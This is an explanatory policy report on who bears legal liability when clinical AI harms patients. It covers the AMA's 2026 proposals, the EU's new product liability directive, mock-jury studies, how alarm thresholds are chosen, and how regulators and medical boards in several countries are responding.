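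On October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's October 13 governance framework, which ties accountability to control.

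On November 9 the association's delegates turned this idea into a lobbying programme. They want laws that would:

- protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended;
- protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation;
- place liability for a defective product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor;
- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error;
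- oblige AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The second item, from NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, would matter most if courts began to treat a failure to use AI as negligent.

A good argument for this programme, besides doctors' self-interest, is that compensation does more to prevent injuries when whoever can fix the fault pays it. Suing the triage nurse might make one nurse more careful, while suing the tool's maker could change the tool in every hospital that uses it.

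Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because many systems are opaque, which makes flaws hard to identify. Their position is fair when the flaw is inside the model, but less convincing when it depends on local conditions that the vendor cannot see, as with the Epic Sepsis Model.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The group has a point about low-risk products, since an acne questionnaire does not need as much surveillance as a triage tool. Its proposal concerns the FDA's duties, but less monitoring after sale would also leave injured patients with less evidence.

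### Does the doctors' proposal leave a patient with nobody to sue?

Who answers for harm depends on how legislators write the two protections for doctors. The table shows how the delegates' policy would apply to different versions of the triage error. It replaces the nurse with a doctor because the policy concerns doctors.

| What went wrong | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|
| The tool had a defect, and the doctor used it as intended | The vendor, manufacturer or distributor |
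| The hospital required the tool, and the tool made a harmful error | The hospital, perhaps with the vendor |
| The hospital set a careless threshold for an optional tool | The hospital, under ordinary negligence law |
| The tool worked as advertised, but this patient was one of its known misses, and nobody was careless | Possibly nobody, as under present law |
| The tool was wrong, the doctor used it as intended, and a careful doctor would have noticed | Possibly nobody, if the protection is broad |
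| The tool was right, and the doctor carelessly overruled it | Possibly nobody, if the protection is broad |

In the fourth case the patient would have no claim today either, because negligence law does not compensate people for bad luck. In the last two cases the patient can sue the doctor today, and a broad protection would end that claim without providing another. When a doctor wrongly overrules good advice, the tool has no defect and its maker owes the patient nothing.

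Narrower wording would avoid this. A statute could provide that declining AI advice is not negligent in itself, while still allowing the patient to prove that a reasonable doctor would have ordered an ECG on the symptoms alone. It could also define "as intended" to include checking the output against the patient. But narrower protection adds less to existing law, which already gives a reasonable doctor a defence.

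The policy also protects physicians, but a nurse usually performs triage. If legislators copied it unchanged, the nurse who accepted level 4 could remain liable for following software while a doctor would not. Her employer would normally pay any damages, but her licence would still be at risk.

Dividing liability by control can also leave the patient without full compensation. Suppose a jury awards her $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the nurse, and the maker is a bankrupt start-up. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, she collects $500,000. Where the defendants are jointly liable, she can collect the full sum from the hospital. Compulsory insurance for makers would fix this problem, which is a strong reason to adopt it even if the rest of the programme is not adopted.

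No-fault compensation would also cover patients harmed by bad luck. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for many treatment injuries regardless of who was to blame, though patients there generally give up the right to sue for compensation.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to address manufacturers' responsibility for harm. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices, apps or patient support programmes are manufacturers under the directive. The directive does not cover free and open-source software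 that is not supplied commercially.

A patient in an EU hospital would still have to prove that the triage tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive eases her burden of proof in stages.

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
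2. If the maker refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the evidence is so technical that she still faces excessive difficulty, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court presumes the rest.
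4. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Other provisions rule out arguments that US makers can use. A contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to the patient. The maker owes her the same compensation even if a nurse or hospital also made a mistake, though it may try to recover part of it from them. The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce or that persist because a safety update is missing.

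The patient could still lose the case. A maker can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Courts will also have to decide how much safety people may expect of software they know will sometimes be wrong. A maker that discloses a 2% miss rate will argue that it never promised a lower one.

Because of the starting date, a tool that a hospital installed in 2025 generally stays under the 1985 rules unless someone later modifies it substantially. Lawyers have long disputed whether those rules apply to software. Each country still sets its own rules for negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

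### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

In the United States a jury may decide whether a clinician was negligent, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which AI recommended a treatment and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

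| AI's advice | What the doctor did | Liability under the usual legal test | How participants judged the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepted | No | More favourably |
| Standard care | Rejected | Yes | Less favourably |
| Non-standard care | Accepted | Yes | About as favourably as a doctor who rejected it |
| Non-standard care | Rejected | No | No clear benefit from having given standard care |

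Participants considered whether the treatment was standard, as the law does, but they also gave doctors some credit for following the software's advice. A doctor who rejects unusual advice from the software and gives standard treatment may therefore have less protection before a jury than in legal theory.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge missed diagnoses, which are closer to the triage case, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They randomly assigned 1,334 US adults to versions of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

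| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist fared 14 to 17 percentage points worse with participants after overruling a correct alert. The radiologist fared only slightly better when the software had made the same mistake, and those differences could be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient when told how often such software is wrong, which gives defence lawyers a reason to ask for the maker's error rates.

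These judgements come from individuals who read a short text. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims end before a jury hears them. Still, lawyers settle cases by guessing what a jury would do, and hospital staff can make the same guess. If the triage tool marks a patient as urgent, a nurse who fears a lawsuit will leave the rating alone even when she thinks it is wrong. If this happened often enough, truly urgent patients would wait longer.

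### Blame without control

The experiments give some support to a complaint clinicians have made for years. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's account a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends health professionals against claims, makes the same argument about doctors. Phillips quotes its warning that doctors risk becoming "the 'liability sink'". If a doctor rejects good advice from the software, a patient can accuse her of ignoring it. If she follows bad advice, she is the obvious person to sue, although she had little control over the software and may have understood little about it.

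This could happen to a competent doctor. In the invented clinic where she signs 120 drafts an hour, about four wrong prescriptions an hour reach patients. If she does this for one hour on each of 200 working days, she signs about 840 of them a year. If one in 1,000 seriously injures someone, she can expect nearly one such injury a year, even if she catches every mistake that anyone could catch in 30 seconds.

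Clinicians feel exposed to liability when they use AI. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians wanted to use it to help patients and colleagues, but said doubts about their legal liability would lead them to avoid its output. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff at one National Health Service trust in England. Clinicians there felt ultimately liable for patients while relying on software whose reasoning they couldn't see. Only six of the 40 were doctors, and the researchers do not claim the results apply elsewhere.

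Neither study shows that courts are blaming clinicians for software errors. The Alabama ruling is only weak evidence that they are. The doctors there stayed in the case because of a procedural mistake, and the widow's cardiologist blamed the clinic for choosing the wrong test for a young man, a decision the clinic controlled.

Some doctors have duties they lack the means to carry out. US rules against discrimination in health care require doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, a provision the AMA opposed. A family doctor who sees one patient's score at a time has no practical way to do that.

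There are two good replies to the blame argument. Doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because an insurer or employer usually does, though a claim can still hurt a doctor's career. More importantly, reviewers who can never be blamed have less reason to look carefully, so removing all liability from clinicians could make their review even weaker than the experiments suggest.

Both replies assume that the reviewer could have done better. Courts could test that assumption by asking whether she had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake, and could treat whoever denied her those things as negligent. For a doctor signing 120 drafts an hour, that is usually the hospital that set the pace. The delegates' policy on required use covers her only if legislators define "required" broadly, because a hospital can call a tool optional and still schedule more work than anyone could do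 without it.

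## How the standard of care changes, and who chooses it

Courts compare a clinician with her reasonable colleagues, so the legal standard of care changes as those colleagues adopt new tools. What patients can expect from their health system also changes. AI can affect both in at least seven ways, and patients have little say in most of them.

| Route | How AI could change care | Who decides | Public say |
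|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | So many clinicians use a tool that care without it looks careless | Clinicians and the hospitals that buy for them | None |
| Specialty guidelines | A committee recommends a tool, or a threshold that a tool calculates | Specialists whom a professional society appoints | Sometimes a comment period or a patient member |
| Court rulings | A court finds that a careful clinician would have used the tool, or ignored it | Judges and jurors | Jurors decide one case at a time |
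| Device regulation | A regulator admits a tool to the market or leaves it unregulated | Officials | Comment periods, and elections at a distance |
| Payment rules | An insurer pays for AI-assisted care, or uses AI to refuse care | Public and private insurers | Some for public insurance, little for private |
| Medical boards | A board disciplines a doctor for how she used AI | Board members, mostly doctors | Public members and open meetings |
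| Software defaults | A ticked box becomes the usual treatment | The vendor, or a hospital that changes the setting | None |

Common practice can change without anyone in authority deciding to change it. Doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey reported an average of 2.3 uses of AI each, up from 1.1 in 2023, and more than three-quarters believed that AI improved their ability to care for patients. Such beliefs can influence a negligence case, because the expert witnesses are doctors too, but they are weak evidence of benefit. A report by the AMA's science council, described in the association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, concluded that the long-term effect on patients' outcomes is still undetermined. In the survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved in decisions about adopting AI.

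Guideline committees work more slowly and ask for better evidence. *The Algorithmic Paradox* (Husain, 2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined how a regulator's approval of an AI tool should lead to a recommendation to use it. The evidence available to committees is also poor. Only 19% of the clinical trials of AI published after 2021 cited CONSORT-AI, the reporting guidelines for such trials. A system that keeps learning may also no longer perform as it did when researchers tested it.

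A recommendation does not always change practice, as autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease shows. The American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-authorised AI systems as an alternative to conventional screening, and Medicare has a national payment rate for the test, yet few clinics bill for it. A doctor who refers her patient to an eye specialist instead is still giving ordinary care.

Courts can set a higher standard of care than the medical profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State considered the case of a woman who had lost most of her field of vision to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not measured the pressure in her eyes until she was 32. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The judges held the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless. The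 next year the state legislature passed a law meant to restore the profession's standard. A court could reason the same way about a cheap AI check that most doctors had not adopted.

Device regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool, not whether patients should get it. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine and has said it never will unless federal law changes, according to DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era*. Much clinical AI never reaches the agency. Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that medium- or high-risk medical AI needs regulation by hospitals or government, but that the FDA's process would often be prohibitively expensive. He saw the clearest need in chatbots that patients use directly, since not even a hospital reviews those.

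FDA guidance from August 2025, described in Becker's Hospital Review, supports plans in which a company sets out in advance how it will modify and test an AI device after authorisation. Such a plan could include changes to the score at which the device triggers an alert. The FDA would have reviewed the plan, but a patient whose score no longer triggered an alert would have no reason to know about it.

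Payment rules can change care without changing anyone's medical opinion, as Medicare's WISeR pilot did. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that 61% of physicians in a 2025 survey were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI in approving treatment. It also reports that Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll the pilot back. Voters can press Congress to change Medicare, but members of a private plan can do little except leave it.

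Software defaults can affect all the other routes. Suppose the vendor of a drafting tool preselects one calcium channel blocker for every patient like the 52-year-old. After a few years most doctors prescribe it. An expert witness testifies that it is the usual choice, an insurer exempts it from prior approval, and a guideline committee notes that doctors prefer it. None of them has compared it with the alternatives, but a doctor who prescribes something else now has to explain why.

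### How to work out a decision threshold

Choosing a threshold means choosing between two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a condition. If she has it, acting brings her a benefit *b* compared with doing nothing. If she does not, acting does her a harm *h*. Across many patients like her, acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

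which rearranges to

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *b*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (*b*) to harm (*h*). It is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm and 50% if the two are equal. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to say how many needless interventions are as bad as one missed case.

Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody wrote it down. The 7.5% in the blood-pressure guideline would follow from this rule if early tablets did about 12 times as much good for a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke as they did harm to a patient who would not (0.925/0.075). In *Helling* the risk was one in 25,000, so a test was worth doing only if finding one case of glaucoma outweighed the nuisance of 24,999 needless tests. The judges thought it did, contrary to the profession's usual practice.

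The two women who disagreed about taking a daily pill have different values of *h*, so the same threshold cannot be right for both. At a risk of 4%, treatment makes sense for a woman who considers the benefit more than 24 times as important as the harm.

#### Two settings of the same software

In this invented example, a hospital runs a warning system on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition it looks for. The hospital can choose between two settings.

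| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 140 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 500 |
| Share of cases found | 90% | 70% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 22% |

Choosing B over A means missing 40 more cases to avoid 1,300 false alarms, or 32.5 fewer false alarms for each extra missed case. B is better if a missed case is less than 32.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better if it is more than 32.5 times as bad.

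The formula gives the same answer. The two settings lead to different treatment for 1,340 patients, 40 of whom have the condition, so the group's average risk is 3.0%. If *b* is 32.5 times *h*, then *h*/(*h* + *b*) is 1/33.5, which is also 3.0%.

The software's accuracy cannot settle which alarm threshold to use, because both thresholds belong to the same model and so have the same score for telling sick patients from healthy ones. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, make this point about tools that predict complications in pregnancy. A high score does not show that a threshold improves outcomes for mothers or babies, or that the treatment triggered by the alarm helps.

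The answer therefore depends on what an alarm leads to. If it leads to a blood test and five minutes of a nurse's time, and a missed patient may die, almost everyone would choose A. The choice is harder in labour wards. Santangelo and colleagues warn that too many alerts from fetal monitoring can contribute to unnecessary caesareans and too few can delay a necessary one. Parents who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether sparing one baby an injury justifies 33 needless operations.

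Staff behaviour can also affect which setting finds more cases. Under A, 91% of the alarms are false, so nurses may begin to dismiss alarms. If they dismissed 30% of the real ones, A would find only 126 cases (180 × 0.7), fewer than B would find if nurses answered every alarm. A loses its advantage once staff dismiss more than about 22% of real alarms. A hospital has to try both settings to learn which finds more cases there.

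### Who should choose the setting?

The people who usually choose a setting experience only some of its effects. A ward nurse deals with each false alarm and seldom learns about a case that the software missed, so she will tend to prefer B. An insurer pays for the follow-up tests and may no longer insure the patient when a missed illness becomes expensive. A hospital's lawyers may lean the other way, because a family is more likely to sue over an injured baby than over an unnecessary caesarean. In England, according to Santangelo and colleagues, obstetric claims made up 11% of clinical negligence claims in 2025/26 but 55% of their value. The vendor risks both lawsuits and nurses' complaints, so its preference is hard to predict.

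Before the test, a patient doesn't know whether she will face a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. In the example, choosing A over B adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance that she has the condition and it is found, and 13 points to her chance of a false alarm. She is in the best position to weigh the two if someone gives her these figures.

A patient can choose the threshold herself when the decision affects only her, such as whether to start a tablet. The clinic could use the published threshold as a starting point and let her move it. She cannot choose the threshold when it sorts a queue or decides which patients a nurse visits first, because a setting that suits her uses up time that other patients need, so somebody has to choose such thresholds for everyone.

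Specialists know best what the harms and benefits are, but they have no special authority on how much a needless operation matters compared with a missed illness. This is a reason to include patients and the public in the choice. The UK National Screening Committee offers a model, since it publishes its reviews of screening programmes for public comment before it advises ministers. A public body could set the ratio between the two harms, or the share of cases that a tool must find, and let each hospital work out the cutoff score that achieves it. A single national cutoff would not work, because the same score catches different shares of cases in different hospitals, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

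Hospitals use far too many thresholds for a committee to debate each one. A less demanding rule would require vendors and hospitals to publish the trade-off behind every threshold, in the form "32.5 false alarms avoided for each extra case missed". Most patients could understand that figure, and a journalist or a patients' group could use it to compare hospitals. A public body could then spend its time on the thresholds that affect the most people or do the most harm when they are wrong.

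### When using AI, or refusing it, becomes negligent

Santangelo and colleagues write that a clinician could be negligent for adopting an inadequately validated tool, and could be criticized for unreasonably failing to use a validated one once clinicians widely accept it and guidelines include it. They would judge the clinician by what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available at the time. The table applies that test to four stages in the life of an imaginary tool.

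| Stage | Clinician relies on the tool | Clinician does not use it, or overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Little testing outside the company | Risky, even if colleagues are enthusiastic | Safe |
| Good trials, few users | Defensible if she uses it as intended and checks the output | Usually safe |
| Guidelines recommend it and most colleagues have it | Ordinary care, unless the output was plainly implausible | She needs a reason |
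| It clearly outperforms clinicians | Ordinary care | Hard to defend if the patient comes to harm |

*Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which the law may reasonably expect professionals to consider a validated tool. That depends on whether the tool is well established, available to the clinician and part of her clinical routine. By these tests, a Swedish radiologist whose hospital already uses Transpara could have a duty to consider it years before one whose clinic has no licence for it. The second radiologist cannot buy the software herself, so it would be fairer to place the duty on her clinic. The paper presents the idea as an analytical category that would work differently in each legal system, and no court has adopted it.

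In *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor in Japan who suspects an abnormality on a scan but withdraws her finding because the AI reports none, harming the patient. A 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the doctor, so she could not use the software's error as an excuse. But Ueda and colleagues also think diagnosis with AI may become the standard, and then failing to use it could breach her duty. If the AI became more accurate than doctors, she could face significant liability for overriding it. They want specialty societies to write guidelines on when a doctor may justifiably overrule the software.

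They would also expect the doctor to keep her ability to diagnose without AI while supervising its output competently. These duties conflict if regular use erodes her skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests it might. A hospital that wants both would have to give its doctors time to work without the software.

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2018), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that malpractice law could lead medicine to rely too heavily on machine learning. Once software clearly outperforms doctors, a hospital takes on legal risk by letting a doctor overrule it, which gives the hospital a reason to take doctors out of the decision. The mock-jury study of radiologists gives this some support, because participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing what the software had found.

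The protection that the AMA's delegates want for doctors who decline AI advice would relieve this pressure by stopping vendors and hospitals from using the threat of lawsuits to promote unproven products. But it could also keep the standard of care from changing when it should. Suppose several large trials later show that a tool prevents a third of late cancer diagnoses, and a doctor refuses to use it out of habit. Her patient could not argue in court that the standard of care had changed, which is how older duties, such as ordering an X-ray after a bad fall, became enforceable. Legislators could avoid this by ending the protection for declining a particular tool once a recognised guideline recommends it.

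### Guidelines that rest on records AI has shaped

Guideline committees and software developers both learn from patients' records. When software has already influenced those records, they can look like independent evidence that its choices were right.

Suppose two blood-pressure drugs work equally well, and software preselects drug A for all 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom are sicker than the rest. Over the following years, 10% of the sicker patients and 5% of the others have a heart attack or stroke, whichever drug they take. Doctors mostly accept drug A but choose drug B for 600 of the sicker patients and 400 of the others.

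| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sicker patients among them | 400 | 600 |
| Heart attacks and strokes | 470 | 80 |
| Rate | 5.2% | 8.0% |

In the raw records, patients on B have over 50% more heart attacks and strokes than patients on A, though the drugs have the same effect. The difference arises because doctors accepted the default, A, in easy cases and thought hard about the difficult ones. A careful researcher would adjust for how sick the patients were, but can do so only if the records include that information. A developer who trains the next version on these records may train it to select A more confidently, and a committee that consults them may also prefer A.

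Records can also omit cases the software missed. Under setting B in the earlier example, the software misses 60 of 200 cases. If 30 of those patients are never diagnosed, the records contain only 170 cases, and the software appears to have found 82% of them when it really found 70%. The condition also looks rarer than it is, which could lead a committee to recommend less testing.

Guideline committees rank randomised trials above studies of records, which protects against this kind of error because a patient's treatment in a trial does not depend on what the software selected. This protection is weaker where there are no trials, which is common, and where insurers or vendors use records without a committee. Nobody has measured how far existing guidelines rest on records that AI has influenced. The effect is probably still small, because most uses of AI in US practice are only a few years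 old.

Hospitals could limit the problem cheaply. They could record both what the software suggested and what the doctor chose, so that researchers could separate the two. They could also turn the software off in a small random sample of cases. Where two drugs seem equally good, a hospital could randomly vary which one is ticked by default and compare the results to gather evidence about the drugs. This would require an ethics committee's approval, and patients would need to be told.

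Doctors also increasingly get guidelines through AI, since summarising research and standards of care is US physicians' most common use of it. A summary that leaves out an exception changes the guideline for everyone who reads only the summary. The AMA plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for showing the evidence behind AI advice, according to TechTarget.

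### What governments have chosen so far

#### United States

In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on decision support software and loosened one condition for leaving such software unregulated. The 2022 version expected unregulated software to give clinicians a list of options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The vendor makes the first judgement that no other option is appropriate, and so decides a small part of the standard of care. The FDA published the new version as final without first issuing a draft for comment.

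The agency has been more open about generative AI. Anyone could comment on its August discussion paper, and it is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. The AMA responded by calling for risk-based oversight. Both the AMA and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, employ staff to answer such consultations. Most patients have no one to do this for them, so few are likely to comment.

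#### United Kingdom

In September 2025 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care, which it planned to publish in 2026. The commission's deputy chair is the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, whose job is to speak for patients. From December 2025 to early February 2026 the agency asked the public as well as companies and clinicians for evidence on questions including how regulators, companies, health care organisations and individuals should share responsibility. A separate legal taskforce consulted in 2026 on whether existing law covers harm from AI.

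Payment may matter more than either in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decides which medicines the health service must fund, and the government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 promised to extend that process to some devices, diagnostic tests and digital products. If the institute approved an AI tool through that process, patients would be entitled to it as they are to an approved drug. The institute publishes drafts for comment and has lay members on its committees. No US body can make such funding decisions for the whole population.

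#### The WHO European Region and Japan

Most governments in Europe have not settled who is liable for an AI error. A World Health Organization survey of its European region, which extends to Central Asia, found liability standards in only four of the 50 countries that replied, out of 53 in the region. About two-thirds of the 50 were already using AI to help with diagnosis. In most of these countries, then, hospitals are changing common practice before legislators have decided who pays when AI makes a mistake.

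Ueda and colleagues think the clear rule in Japan's 2018 notice needs reassessment as AI becomes more autonomous. They favour what Japanese policymakers call agile governance, in which government, companies, specialty societies, patients' organisations and members of the public keep revising the rules together. They also want an investigation body for accidents and a compensation fund that pays injured patients without first establishing fault. Continuous revision suits software that changes every few months, but it takes a lot of volunteers' time, and a patients' organisation with two employees cannot attend as many meetings as a vendor.

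### Medical boards and the November proceedings

State medical boards license and discipline US doctors, so they could shape the standard of care case by case. But a review of public minutes from 63 boards found AI on the agenda of only 24 since 2023, according to Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

Boards also risk losing the decision to other agencies, as Utah's did over the renewal pilot. Utah, Delaware, Kansas and Texas have passed laws creating sandboxes, in which companies may test health AI under relaxed rules. Seven more states had bills pending in June 2026. Because elected legislators created the sandboxes, the offices that run them have a better democratic claim to make the decision than a board made up mostly of doctors. But an office set up to help companies test products may hear less from patients who had a bad experience than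 a board that receives their complaints.

In May 2024, delegates from the 70 state boards adopted a policy on AI through the Federation of State Medical Boards. Its central statement, quoted in JD Supra, is that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Under the policy, boards should give more scrutiny to tools that come closer to practising medicine, from administrative software at the low end to decision support at the high end.

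This approach works only where there is a physician to discipline. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the policy it adopted in November 2026 that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The policy protects both the meaning of a licence and doctors' income. It also means a board can act against autonomous software only through a doctor connected with it, and Utah has promised not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on Doctronic's renewals. Legislators could give boards power over the companies or create a separate licence for software, which the AMA's June resolution had proposed to study. The FSMB has set up a workgroup on AI in medical practice that will review its 2024 policy and the regulation of AI services sold directly to patients.

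On November 12 the AMA and the federation published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI in medicine. The press release *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists three priorities: modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. Such proceedings are not binding, but state legislators often ask the two organisations for advice on medical practice.

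The federation's 2024 policy holds physicians accountable for harm, while the AMA's delegates want to shield physicians from liability when they use a product as intended. The positions can be reconciled if boards discipline careless doctors and courts make vendors pay for faulty products, because discipline and compensation serve different purposes. They conflict if legislators write the AMA's protection so broadly that a doctor who signed an obviously wrong prescription could cite it before a board as well as a court. State legislatures would have to settle that, and patients can testify at their hearings.
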